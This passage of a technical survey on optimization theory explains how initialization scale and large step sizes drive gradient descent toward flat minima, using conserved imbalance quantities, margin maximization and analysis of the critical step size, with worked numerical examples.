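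The initial weights must also be very small. The theorem requires 32L√ε ≤ 1, which for ten layers limits the norm of each initial layer to about 0.0018. Training from such small weights can take extremely long. Suppose all L layers are equal single weights w and the target output is 1. While w is small, it grows at the rate 2w^(L−1). With three layers and the largest initial weights the theorem allows, about 0.006, the weights take about 83 units of time to reach normal size. With ten layers, they take about 6 × 10²⁰. The theorem describes where the flow ends but gives no useful bound on how long it takes to get there.

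The condition number in the bound reflects a real effect. For example, if the four inputs are (±1, ±10), in all combinations of signs, and the target is the first coordinate, then the eigenvalues of Σ are 1 and 100. A two-layer network with one hidden unit, incoming weights (w₁, w₂) and outgoing weight b, fits these data when bw₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

| Minimum | b | w₁ | Imbalance w₁² − b² | Sharpness |
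|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached from a very small start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| Flatter alternative | 0.317 | 3.154 | 9.85 | 20.1 |

The steep direction at the first minimum is w₂, because the second input is large and b passes its effect to the output in full. A smaller b would reduce the steepness, but gradient flow from small initial weights cannot produce the imbalance this requires. If the larger eigenvalue is κ instead of 100, the same calculation gives a ratio of √(κ − 1) between the two sharpness values. Small initial weights therefore lead to a flat minimum only when the data are reasonably well conditioned.

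### Why sharpness rises on the way

Sharpness usually increases during this kind of training, even though the flow ends near the lowest sharpness a minimizer can have. Ten single-number layers that all start at 0.1 have a starting sharpness of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, because changing any one weight hardly moves an output that is already close to zero. The flattest minimizers of that network have a sharpness of 20, so sharpness has to rise at least that far for the flow to fit the data. A rise in sharpness, such as Cohen and colleagues saw in real networks before the edge of stability, is therefore no sign that training is heading for a minimum that is sharp for the network being trained.

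Marion and Chizat tested the theory with gradient descent on a ten-layer linear network, using 50 examples with five inputs each and learning rates η from 0.005 to 0.2. When the starting weights were small, the final sharpness lay between the theoretical bounds and did not depend on the learning rate. Larger starting weights led to sharper minima, until the final sharpness levelled off at 2/η. In two runs whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.35, training reached the edge of stability with η = 0.1, where 2/η is 20, but not with η = 0.02, where 2/η is 100. The preference for flat minima therefore comes from the small starting weights, and the step size sets the cap on sharpness when the starting weights are larger.

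They saw the same pattern in a nonlinear network with GELU activations trained on noiseless targets. When they added noise to the targets, the sharpness reached 2/η at every learning rate and initial weight scale they tried. They suspect that the network was fitting the noise, which requires a sharper solution. If so, starting from small weights does not keep a flexible network's sharpness low when the data are hard to fit.

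### Starting near the identity

Residual networks add each layer's output to its input, and in a linear version the layers start close to the identity matrix I. Marion and Chizat study the initial weights W_k = I + (s/√(Ld))N_k, where L is the number of layers, d is the width, N_k is a matrix of standard Gaussian random numbers and s sets the amount of randomness. A fixed vector p maps the final layer's output to a single number.

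The layers here have full rank, so the argument for small weights does not apply. The proof shows that the product of any run of layers from either end of the network neither grows too large nor shrinks too close to zero as long as the layers stay near their starting values. The gradient then remains large compared with the excess loss, and the loss falls so fast that the layers move little. Each layer ends within a constant divided by L of its starting value. The norms of the layers stay close to one another and to the smallest size that fits the data. For wide and deep enough networks, the final sharpness is, with high probability, at most C·Λ/λ times S_min, where the constant C depends only on s.

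This theorem is weaker than it looks in two respects. The constant C exceeds 256 in the proof, and the proof also requires the starting loss to exceed its minimum by less than 2⁻³⁶λ²‖p‖²/Λ. The coefficients of the starting network must therefore lie within about four millionths of ‖p‖ from w*, so the theorem covers only networks that are almost correct before training. In experiments where p was a random vector, Marion and Chizat found much the same behaviour as with small weights, which suggests that this behaviour occurs for a far wider range of starting networks.

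Mulayoff and Michaeli have a sharper result for gradient flow that starts at exactly the identity, and it also allows several outputs. If the data are white and all the layers are square, every minimum that gradient flow reaches is one of the flattest. The conservation law gives a short proof. Adjacent layers have no mismatch at the identity, so W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} = W_kW_kᵀ at all times. Substituting this repeatedly into TᵀT gives (W₁ᵀW₁)^L, so each layer has spectral norm σ^(1/L), which is their sufficient condition for a flattest minimum. The argument works for any start without mismatch, but it needs white data, as the example with inputs (±1, ±10) shows.

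They also trained ReLU networks with stochastic gradient descent to remove noise from images of handwritten digits. Networks that started at the identity reached flatter minima and tolerated larger step sizes than networks with a standard random start. The lowest sharpness at each depth grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, as in the linear theory.

### Classification and the margin

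In two-class classification, each label yₙ is +1 or −1 and the sign of the network's output f(θ; xₙ) is the prediction. The margin qₙ = yₙf(θ; xₙ) is positive when the prediction is correct. The exponential loss is the sum of e^(−qₙ) over the training examples. The logistic loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−qₙ)), which is nearly equal to the exponential loss when the margins are large.

Suppose a homogeneous network of degree L classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying all its weights by c > 1 multiplies every margin by c^L and lowers the loss. The loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, and Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) point out in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* that approaching zero requires weights that grow without bound. The predicted classes depend only on the direction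 θ/‖θ‖. The normalized margin divides the smallest margin qₙ by ‖θ‖^L, which removes the effect of weight length so that directions can be compared.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that gradient flow tends to increase this quantity. They assume that the exponential loss ℓ falls below 1 at some time, which implies that every example is classified correctly. From then on, the smoothed margin

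γ = log(1/ℓ)/‖θ‖^L

never decreases, and its distance from the normalized margin shrinks to zero. The result covers ReLU networks without biases.

The proof splits the velocity of the weights into an outward part of size r, which lengthens θ, and a sideways part of size s, which turns it. The loss falls at the rate r² + s². Homogeneity gives θ·∇qₙ = Lqₙ, and each qₙ is at least log(1/ℓ), so r is at least Lℓ·log(1/ℓ)/‖θ‖. The logarithm of log(1/ℓ) therefore grows at a rate of at least Lr/‖θ‖ + Ls²/(r‖θ‖), while the logarithm of ‖θ‖^L grows at exactly Lr/‖θ‖. Subtracting shows that the logarithm of the smoothed margin, log(1/ℓ)/‖θ‖^L, grows at a rate of at least Ls²/(r‖θ‖), so the margin grows whenever the weights change direction.

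Since the margin cannot grow forever, the direction must at times be almost still. Lyu and Li show that any limit of the direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimizing ½‖θ‖² subject to qₙ ≥ 1 for every example, which is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin. These conditions require θ to be a combination of the gradients of the margins, with non-negative coefficients, to which only examples with qₙ = 1 contribute. They guarantee the largest possible margin for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, where Lyu and Li note that one can easily construct cases in which training ends with a smaller margin.

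Their theorem leaves open whether the direction converges, and they construct a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. According to Schechtman and Schreuder's summary, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction converges to a single limit for gradient flow on practically all homogeneous networks in use.

The initial weights matter less in classification than in regression. Gradient flow still conserves the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers, but the norms go to infinity, so the difference becomes negligible relative to them. For example, if two weights u and v have the loss e^(−uv) and start with u² − v² = 4, their ratio tends to 1. The effect of an unbalanced start fades very slowly, though, because the weight norm grows only as (log t)^(1/L).

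### Why raw sharpness vanishes

Growing weights also make sharpness useless for comparing solutions. The Hessian of the exponential loss is the sum over examples of

e^(−qₙ)(∇qₙ∇qₙᵀ − ∇²qₙ).

By homogeneity, ∇qₙ scales as ‖θ‖^(L−1) and ∇²qₙ as ‖θ‖^(L−2). Let G and H be the largest sizes that these two take on weights of length one. The sharpness is then at most

ℓ·(G²‖θ‖^(2L−2) + H‖θ‖^(L−2)).

Along any fixed direction that classifies all the examples correctly, ℓ falls exponentially in ‖θ‖^L while the bracket grows only as a power of ‖θ‖, so the sharpness tends to zero whatever the margin. The same bound holds for the logistic loss if ℓ in the bound is replaced by the exponential loss, and for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists.

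Gradient flow behaves the same way. Lyu and Li prove that the loss falls in proportion to 1/(t(log t)^(2−2/L)) and that ‖θ‖ grows as (log t)^(1/L). The logarithms cancel when both rates are put into the bound, so the sharpness falls at least as fast as a constant over t. With any fixed step size η, the sharpness then ends up far below the threshold 2/η if gradient descent runs long enough. This is consistent with Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent, which allows step sizes that grow roughly as one over the loss. When they raised the learning rate in this way for a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the normalized margin after 10,000 passes through the data was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate.

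A linear classifier with one training example shows why sharpness cannot rank solutions by margin. Let the input be (1, 0) with label +1. Weights along (1, 0) have normalized margin 1, and weights along (0.6, 0.8) have normalized margin 0.6. When both weight vectors have length 10, the sharpness is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the first direction and 0.0025 for the second, so the solution with the larger margin is flatter. But at length 20 the second direction has sharpness 6.1 × 10⁻⁶, lower than the first at length 10. Comparing the two directions at equal loss does not help either, because sharpness equals the loss in this example.

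### Margins beyond homogeneous networks and gradient descent

Later work extends Lyu and Li's theorem to other networks and optimizers. These results concern margins, and none bounds the curvature of the loss at the solution.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, relax the assumption of exact homogeneity. For a network that is homogeneous of degree M, θ·∇f − Mf is zero. They allow it to be non-zero as long as it grows more slowly than ‖θ‖^M. Networks with biases, residual connections, GELU activations or ReLU attention meet this condition, but those with normalization layers or the softmax attention of standard transformers do not. If the loss falls below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from homogeneous, then from that point on a modified margin increases and the direction of the weights converges. Under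 a further condition on the gradients, the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions for the homogeneous network that the original approaches as its weights grow, in which GELU becomes ReLU.

The theorem also holds for gradient descent with any step size η, provided that the loss has first fallen to the order of 1/η. This condition is natural because the sharpness vanishes. For this case Cai and colleagues assume that the first and second derivatives of the network grow no faster than powers of ‖θ‖, so the bound above also applies to their networks and shows that their sharpness tends to zero.

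The earlier theorems for finite steps exclude networks with kinks, so they left open stochastic training of ReLU networks. Schechtman and Schreuder prove that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size also drives the direction of the weights towards the stationary points of the normalized margin. They assume that the margin stays above some positive value late in training.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that other optimizers favour other margins. Adam, which gives each weight its own step size, favours directions with a large margin relative to the largest absolute weight instead of the ordinary length of the weight vector. Muon, which turns each matrix of accumulated gradients into one whose non-zero singular values are all 1, favours a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer.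 The analysis uses continuous time and a decaying learning rate, and assumes that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin. It also omits the small constant that practical versions of Adam add to avoid division by zero. An earlier analysis that kept this constant found that Adam favours the ordinary margin, because late in training the constant outweighs the shrinking gradients and Adam behaves like gradient descent.

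For a linear classifier with the single input (3, 1), maximizing the ordinary margin gives weights in the ratio 3 to 1, while maximizing the margin that Adam favours gives equal weights. At equal loss, both solutions have the same sharpness, ten times the loss.

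## Gradient descent with finite steps on products of weights

Gradient flow conserves the imbalance, but gradient descent takes straight steps that each depart slightly from the flow's curved path. When the model is a product of weights, these departures usually shrink the imbalance, by an amount that depends on the step size and on how large the errors are during training. At very large step sizes, the minimum that gradient descent reaches can become unpredictable.

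### What one step does to the imbalance

Take the two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² again, with imbalance h = u² − v², and let ρ = uv − 1 be the error. The gradient is (ρv, ρu), so one step with step size η gives

u′ = u − ηρv and v′ = v − ηρu.

Squaring both produces the same term −2ηρuv in u′² and in v′². It cancels in the difference, which is the conservation law of gradient flow. The terms in η² do not cancel, and they leave

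h′ = (1 − η²ρ²)h.

The identity is exact. As *The Map Behind the Flow* points out, the imbalance shrinks in size whenever |ηρ| is between 0 and √2, and keeps its sign if |ηρ| is below 1.

Suppose gradient descent starts at (2, 0) with η = 0.4. The error is −1, so the first step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − 0.16, reducing it from 4 to 3.36. The weights are now (2, 0.8) and the error is 0.6, and the next step reduces the imbalance to 3.17. The error then quickly approaches zero, and the imbalance settles near 3.06. The final sharpness is √(3.06² + 4), about 3.65, compared with 4.47 for gradient flow from the same start.

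| Step size η | Imbalance at the end | Sharpness at the end | Threshold 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 4 | 4.47 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.94 | 4.42 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 3.06 | 3.65 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 2.61 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 2.003 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | −0.09 | 2.002 | 2.5 |

Gradient descent with small steps reduces the imbalance only slightly. Each step removes a fraction η²ρ² of it, where ρ is the error, and the number of steps before the error vanishes grows as 1/η, so the total reduction is proportional to η. Starting from (2, 0), the first-order estimate of the fraction removed is about 0.12η, or 0.12% at η = 0.01. At η = 0.4, the minimum that gradient flow reaches would have been stable, since its sharpness of 4.47 is below the threshold 2/η = 5. The run still ended at a flatter minimum because the large errors in the first few steps reduced the imbalance.

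In the run at η = 0.8, the second step has ηρ = 1.76, which exceeds √2, and the imbalance jumps from 1.44 to −3.02 before later steps shrink it again. That step also makes both weights negative, and the linear model goes on to fit the target with two negative weights. A ReLU unit would not recover, because a negative incoming weight u gives zero output and zero gradient on the input 1.

### Two factors

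Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved that this kind of balancing happens from almost every start. In their simplest case the model is an inner product x·y of two vectors, the target is a positive number μ, and the loss is ½(μ − x·y)². The sharpness at any minimum is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². If the step size satisfies

η ≤ min{4/(‖x₀‖² + ‖y₀‖² + 4μ), 1/(3μ)},

where x₀ and y₀ are the starting vectors, then gradient descent converges to a minimum with ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² ≤ 2/η.

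If gradient descent starts close to a very unbalanced minimum of sharpness S₀, the largest step size the theorem allows is nearly 4/S₀, twice the stability limit of that minimum. At this step size, gradient descent leaves that minimum, ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² falls at every step or every other step, and the iterates then converge to a minimum flat enough to be stable. The final ‖x − y‖² is less than half its starting value plus 2μ.

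Their experiments show more balancing than the theorem guarantees. With μ = 1, η ≈ 0.0122, and ten-dimensional starting vectors of length 18 and 0.09, the distance ‖x − y‖ fell from 17.9986 to 0.0154, while the theorem guarantees only that it ends below about 12.7. The theorem does not cover the run from (2, 0) at η = 0.4, because the largest step size it allows there is 1/3. Wang and colleagues extend the convergence proof to one matrix problem, approximating a multiple of the identity by a product of two vectors. For general matrices, they do not prove convergence, and their balancing bound applies only to runs that converge.

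### Scalar networks of any depth

A scalar network multiplies D weights w₁, …, w_D, each a single number. Let π be their product and ρ = π − 1 the error, so that the loss is ½ρ². One step changes w_i to w_i − ηρπ/w_i. Squaring and subtracting, as before, gives

w_i′² − w_j′² = (w_i² − w_j²)(1 − η²ρ²q²),

where q is the product of all the weights except w_i and w_j. With two weights, q = 1 and the earlier identity returns.

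*Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues, 2023) tracks flatness during training with φ, the sharpness at the point where gradient flow would end if it started from the current weights. For two weights φ = √(h² + 4), and in the run from (2, 0) at η = 0.4 it is 4.47, 3.91, 3.75 and 3.67 before settling at 3.65. The loss and the current sharpness may go up and down during training, but φ does not increase, and it equals the ordinary sharpness once training has converged.

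Their theorem applies in a set of weights that satisfy three conditions:

- The product π lies between 0 and some bound B above 1.
- From every point on the same gradient flow path with a product in that range, one gradient step gives a product that is still in the range.
- φ is at most 2√2/η.

Gradient descent that starts in this set never leaves it, and φ never increases. The set is non-empty whenever some minimum has sharpness below 2/η. If a run starts outside the set, φ can increase. For example, the second step of the run from (2, 0) at η = 0.8 raises φ from 2.46 to 3.62.

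The proof compares the end points that gradient flow reaches from the weights before and after one gradient descent step. Kreisler and colleagues rank the weights at each end point by size and show that a step inside the set never widens the gap between the squares of neighbouring weights. Gradient flow conserves these gaps, so the new end point's gaps are no larger than the old one's. The weights at each end point have product 1.

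Let a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … be the weights of the new end point and b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … those of the old one, all taken as positive. The gaps between squared weights are no larger at the new end point, so a_i² − b_i² never decreases with i. The new end point therefore has smaller or equal weights at the top of the ranking and larger or equal weights at the bottom. Since the total products are equal, for every k the product of the k largest weights is no greater at the new end point than at the old one. This means that the logarithms of the old weights majorize those of the new ones. The sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the terms 1/w_i², or e^(−2x_i) with x_i = log w_i. Each term is a convex function of x_i, so majorization implies that the sum is no larger at the new end point. Hence φ does not increase.

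A second theorem limits how far φ falls. Suppose φ has dropped to (2 − δ)/η for some δ up to 0.4, and the loss is at most δ²/200. The loss then decays exponentially, and φ never falls below (2/η)(1 − δ). In a four-layer scalar network with η = 0.2, for example, 2/η is 10. If φ reaches 9.5 while the loss is below 0.00005, the final sharpness is at least 9, whereas the network's flattest minimum, where all weights are equal, has a sharpness of 4.

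Their run with these settings ended slightly below 10. Runs that start with φ near 2/η but a large loss can end considerably lower, because large errors keep shrinking the gaps. The monotone decrease of φ also matters when the step size falls late in training. If the step size drops almost to zero, the rest of the run follows gradient flow and ends at the current φ, so a longer phase with large steps gives a flatter minimum. Kreisler and colleagues saw a similar decrease of φ in practical networks, which a later section covers.

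### How far one burst of oscillation flattens

*The Map Behind the Flow* calculates where training ends when it starts near a slightly unstable minimum. In the two-weight model with η below 1, the stable minima are those whose imbalance h satisfies |h| < (2/η)√(1 − η²). Just outside this range, a tiny error grows and flips sign at each step, and each oscillation reduces both the imbalance and the sharpness. The error is at its largest when the sharpness falls below 2/η, so the sharpness keeps falling while the error dies out.

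Let ε be η times the sharpness of a minimum, minus 2. It is positive at unstable minima and negative at stable ones. Let m = 2(1 − η²)/η². Averaging over the fast oscillation gives a law that one can write as

1/(m + 2ε_start) + 1/(m + 2ε_end) = 2/m.

When gradient descent starts slightly above the sharpness threshold, it ends about as far below it. At η = 0.9 the threshold is 2.22, and a run that starts at sharpness 2.33 ends near 2.16, still above the flattest minimum's sharpness of 2. Under this law, ε_end also never falls below −m/4, which corresponds to a sharpness of about 2.09 at η = 0.9. For every η between 0.64 and 1, this lower bound is above the sharpness of the flattest minimum.

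Direct simulations match the law when η is close to 1. The law assumes that the run starts near the threshold with a tiny initial error. Runs with a large initial error can end below the floor. For example, at η = 0.8 the floor is about 2.15, but the run from (2, 0) ended at 2.002.

More than one output makes the picture less favourable. Replace u by a vector x with loss ½‖xy − d‖², where y is a number and d the target vector. The error z = xy − d can now point sideways to x. The imbalance ‖x‖² − y² then obeys

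h′ = (1 − η²‖z‖²)h + η²(‖x‖²‖z‖² − (x·z)²),

and the second term never reduces h. With x = (1, 0), y = 1 and d = (1, 1), the start is perfectly balanced. One step moves x to (1, η) and leaves y at 1, so the imbalance becomes η². For large steps the balanced state still attracts nearby runs in this model, but the paper reports that inputs with unequal scales can leave training permanently unbalanced.

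Step size can also select flat minima in a model with no rescaling symmetry. For one tanh unit with the loss ½(v·tanh(w) − 1)², the minima have sharpness 2t² + 1/t² − 2, where t = tanh(w). The sharpness approaches 1 for very large w and is lowest, at 0.83, when t² = 1/√2. With step sizes between 2 and 2.41, the minima with large w become unstable and only those in a window around the flattest one remain stable. This selection therefore does not require homogeneity, although homogeneity makes the minima and their sharpness easy to calculate.

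### When no minimum is stable

If η exceeds 1 in the two-weight model, even the flattest minimum, (1, 1), is unstable. Gradient descent can still stay bounded, but it then never stops oscillating, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. Moon (2026) proved in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* that for η between 1 and 2, almost every start in an explicit region approaches the line u = v. For η between 1 and √5 − 1 ≈ 1.24, the run ends up alternating between two balanced points. At η = 1.1, the output uv alternates between about 0.66 and 1.25, so the loss stays above zero even though the weights are balanced.

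Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, prove a version for products of L square matrices that must reproduce a target matrix. They initialize the last layer to zero and every other layer to a small multiple α of the identity. Each layer's singular vectors stay aligned with the target's, so training splits into a separate scalar problem for each singular value σ of the target. As in the previous section, no minimum is flatter than the balanced one.

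For one of these problems, let S = Lσ^(2−2/L), its sharpness at the balanced minimum. If η lies between 2/S and 2√2/S and α is small enough, the gap between the squared singular values of the last layer and any other layer never grows. The proof guarantees a strict decrease only while the product is below its target. Since the oscillation keeps crossing the target, Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the gap goes to zero, and it does so in their simulations. If η is just below the stability limit of 2/S, the oscillation stops and the gap freezes at a non-zero value.

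Components for several singular values can oscillate at once. For a three-layer network and a target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9, the thresholds 2/S are 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. At a step size between the first two, only the component for 10 keeps oscillating and the others converge. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using a large step size to reach the balanced region and then reducing it so that the network can settle at a flat minimum.

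The assumption of aligned singular vectors matters for targets with similar singular values. For two layers and a target with singular values s₁ > s₂, *The Map Behind the Flow* shows that alignment survives small disturbances only if η(s₁ + s₂) < 2. The component for s₁ starts to oscillate permanently at ηs₁ = 1. For s₁ = 10 and s₂ = 9.5, the aligned oscillation is therefore stable only for η between 0.1 and about 0.1026. At larger η, simulated runs end in an oscillation with misaligned singular vectors.

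### Parallel pathways

Imbalance can also arise between parallel parts of a network. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, study linear networks that add the outputs of H separate pathways, each with L layers. For one singular value σ of the target, pathway h contributes a share σ_h, and the shares add up to σ. If the layers within each pathway are balanced, the sharpness that this singular value contributes at a minimum is

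L(σ₁^(2−2/L) + … + σ_H^(2−2/L)).

For L above 2 the exponent is greater than 1, so the sum is smallest when all the shares are equal. The sharpness is then H^(2/L−1) times that of a single active pathway. For two pathways of 20 layers and σ = 1, equal sharing lowers it from 20 to about 10.7. With two layers the exponent is 1, and sharing makes no difference.

Gradient flow moves away from equal sharing when training starts from small weights. Let w_h be the common weight in the layers of pathway h. While the output is below its target, w_h grows at a rate proportional to w_h^(L−1), so a small gap between the pathways widens. The flow conserves the difference between w₁^(2−L) and w₂^(2−L). With three layers, starting weights of 0.11 and 0.10 lead to final shares of about 87% and 13%, and starting weights of 0.011 and 0.010 lead to about 99.9% and 0.1%. As the starting weights approach zero,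 gradient flow ends close to the sharpest of these minima. The previous section's result for small weights, which covers networks with a single pathway, therefore does not extend to parallel pathways.

Large steps reverse the concentration. In the network with 20 layers, the single-pathway solution is unstable for η above 0.1. Training first concentrates the signal in one pathway, as gradient flow does. The sharpness then passes 2/η, the output oscillates, and the signal spreads into the other pathway until the sharpness falls back to 2/η. Equal sharing requires a step size near 2/10.7 ≈ 0.187, and intermediate step sizes lead to partial sharing. Kim and Lee prove the sharpness formula, but their argument for the drift assumes that the oscillation stabilizes itself, with an error that alternates in sign.

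They also distinguish balancing layers from balancing pathways. Under gradient flow, layers are unbalanced only if they start that way, so large steps correct an imbalance in the initial weights. Pathways, however, become unequal during gradient flow, so large steps counteract an effect of training. When the pathways have different depths, the shallowest one gets the largest share in the flattest solution, but a smaller share than under gradient flow.

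### The critical step size

The results so far suggest that larger steps lead to flatter minima, but the pattern breaks down close to divergence. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found exactly where that happens for the inner-product model. For the two-weight loss, let

Q = u² + v² + √((u² + v²)² − 16(uv − 1)).

For almost every starting point, gradient descent converges to a minimum if η is below both 1 and 8/Q, and fails to converge to any minimum if η is above either. For the starting point (2, 0), Q is 9.66, so the critical step size is about 0.828.

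Moon gives a geometric proof. For each number δ between 0 and 2, consider the ellipse

u² + v² − δuv = 4/δ − δ.

The ellipses are nested, and they shrink towards a segment of the line u = v as δ approaches 2. Each point off that segment lies on exactly one of them, the one with δ = 8/Q. To see where a step leads, take the expression δ(u² + v²) − δ²uv + δ² − 4, which is zero on the ellipse and negative inside it. After one step from a point on the ellipse, its value is

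−η(δ − η)(4 − δ²)ρ².

If δ is greater than η, this is negative whenever the error ρ is not zero. Each step therefore lands inside the current ellipse, and Q falls throughout training, even where Kreisler and colleagues' φ can rise. In the run from (2, 0) at η = 0.8, φ jumped at the second step, but Q fell from 9.36 to 7.49.

At a minimum of the loss, Q is twice the sharpness. So when the step size is below the critical value, the final sharpness is at most half the starting value of Q, and the usual limit of 2/η also applies.

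### Sensitivity near the critical step size

The ellipse with δ = η is the boundary between convergence and divergence. On it, the value after one step is exactly zero, so a point on the boundary stays there. Describe the points on this ellipse by an angle θ, with

u + v = 2√((2 + η)/η)·cos θ and u − v = 2√((2 − η)/η)·sin θ.

Then ηρ = 2cos 2θ, and one step turns θ into π − 3θ. Each step triples the angle between two nearby points and wraps the boundary around itself three times. A difference of one millionth of a radian grows to more than one radian after 13 steps. Gradient descent started just inside the boundary first moves almost as it would on the boundary and then drifts inwards, and the minimum it reaches depends on where along the boundary it begins to drift.

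With η = 0.4 and starts of the form (u, 0), the boundary is at u ≈ 3.098. Gradient flow from each of the starts below reaches a solution with sharpness above 9.

| Start | Sharpness at the end of gradient descent |
|---|---|
| (3.00, 0) | 2.02 |
| (3.02, 0) | 2.20 |
| (3.05, 0) | 3.31 |
| (3.09, 0) | 2.24 |

Liang and Montúfar prove that arbitrarily close to any point on the boundary, there are starting points that converge to minima of any possible norm, to minima with arbitrarily large imbalance, and to the saddle at (0, 0). The starting points that lead to the saddle or to minima sharper than 2/η have measure zero. But for any interval of sharpness between the lowest value and 2/η, every neighbourhood of a boundary point contains a positive-measure set of starting points that converge to minima with sharpness in that interval. They conclude that near the critical step size there is no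 simple implicit bias towards balance, small norm or flatness.

Liang and Montúfar prove that the number of distinguishable training paths of length N grows at least as fast as 3^N, and that gradient descent has periodic orbits of every length. They also prove that, for two scalar weights, any continuous quantity that gradient descent conserves must be constant. The results carry over to matrix factorization when the columns that learn different singular values start out orthogonal, as they do with identity initialization. They observed similar sensitivity in ReLU networks, which a later section covers.

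Weight decay makes convergence harder to predict, although it makes the final sharpness predictable for runs that converge. With a penalty ½λ(u² + v²) and λ below 1, the two-weight loss has two equally sharp minima, at the points with u = v and u² = 1 − λ. Under a limit on λ, gradient descent goes to the minimum nearer to the start if η < 4/(4λ + Q), and it converges to one of the two if η < 8/(4λ + Q). From (2, 0) with λ = 0.1, these bounds on η are about 0.40 and 0.80. Close to the boundary between convergence and divergence, tiny changes in the starting point change which minimum gradient descent reaches, and the boundary becomes a fractal.

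### How the results fit together

The theorems on flattening and on chaos apply to different combinations of starting point and step size. When gradient descent on the two-weight model starts near a minimum of sharpness S₀, Q is close to 2S₀, so the convergence condition η < 8/Q becomes approximately S₀ < 4/η. For η below 1 and almost every starting point, the cases are as follows.

| Sharpness of the nearby minimum | Outcome of gradient descent |
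|---|---|
| Below 2/η | Converges close by, with almost no flattening |
| Between 2/η and 4/η | Leaves and converges to a flatter minimum, below 2/η |
| Just below 4/η | Ends below 2/η, but small changes in the start decide where |
| Above 4/η | Diverges |

Hofmann's burst law applies just above 2/η. Wang and colleagues' theorem covers starts up to about 4/η − 4 if η is at most 1/3, so for small η it reaches nearly to the boundary. Their example with almost perfect balance is also near the boundary, since the critical step size for that start is about 0.0123, only about 1% above the step size they used. Its very flat end point is therefore one of many that nearby starts could reach. Even there, the bound of 2/η holds for almost every start that converges, because it follows from stability.

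A final sharpness below 2/η is a much weaker result than reaching the flattest minimum. Each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²ρ², so the weights move toward flatter minima only while the error is nonzero, and the error dies out once they are near a stable minimum. At η = 0.01, any minimum of the two-weight model with sharpness between 2 and 200 is stable, and a run that gets close to one stays there. At η = 0.9, the stable range is only 2 to 2.22, and nearly every convergent run ends close to the flattest minimum because only minima close to it are stable.

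Gradient descent reaches the flattest minimum more reliably if the oscillation lasts. In the two-weight model, a step size between 1 and 1.24 drives the weights to balance, and later reducing it below 1 lets the loss fall to zero at (1, 1) or its mirror image (−1, −1). The step size must exceed 2 divided by the sharpness of the flattest minimum, but not by so much that training diverges. The next section discusses the central flow, which describes the average path through such oscillations for general losses.

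## Gradient descent near a manifold of minima in general models

Most of the models in the previous section are products of weights, which have a rescaling symmetry, but large steps also favoured flatter minima in a single tanh unit, which lacks this symmetry. The effect doesn't depend on symmetry. When gradient descent oscillates across a valley in the loss surface that is steeper in some places than in others, the oscillation drives the weights towards the less steep places.

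### How oscillation lowers sharpness

Suppose the sharpness S is close to 2/η. Each step multiplies the displacement along the top eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − ηS, which is close to −1, so the iterate jumps back and forth between the walls of the valley. Write the iterate as w + xq, where w is its average position over a few steps, q is the top eigenvector with length one, and x is a displacement that changes sign at every step. Expanding the gradient around w gives

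∇L(w + xq) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS(w)q + ½x²∇S(w).

The first term is the ordinary gradient, and the second produces the oscillation. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss. S(w) is the curvature of the loss along q, so its rate of change with w is a third derivative. The direction q also changes with w, but this has no first-order effect because q already maximizes the curvature. Over a pair of steps the second term cancels, since x changes sign, while the third adds up, since x² does not. If σ² is the average of x², the average position moves at each step by about

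−η(∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)).

Gradient descent therefore moves toward lower sharpness as well as lower loss, and the drift toward lower sharpness is proportional to the squared amplitude of the oscillation.

The two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² illustrates the effect. Suppose the iterate alternates between (2.05, 0.7) and (1.95, 0.3), on either side of the minimum (2, 0.5). The gradients at these points are about (0.305, 0.892) and (−0.125, −0.809), which nearly cancel but average to (0.090, 0.041). A step against this average lowers u more than v, towards the flattest minimum at (1, 1). With η = 2/4.25, the stability limit at (2, 0.5), the step lowers the imbalance by about 0.15. The exact identity from the previous section, in which each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²ρ², gives the same figure, so the shrinking imbalance is a special case of the general push.

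### A cap on sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, used this expansion to explain why training at the edge of stability does not diverge. In many networks, descending the loss raises the sharpness. Let α = −∇L·∇S measure the strength of this tendency, let β = ‖∇S‖², and let d be the sharpness minus 2/η. In the simplest case, with α and β constant, the oscillation and the sharpness obey

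x ← −(1 + ηd)x and d ← d + η(α − ½βx²).

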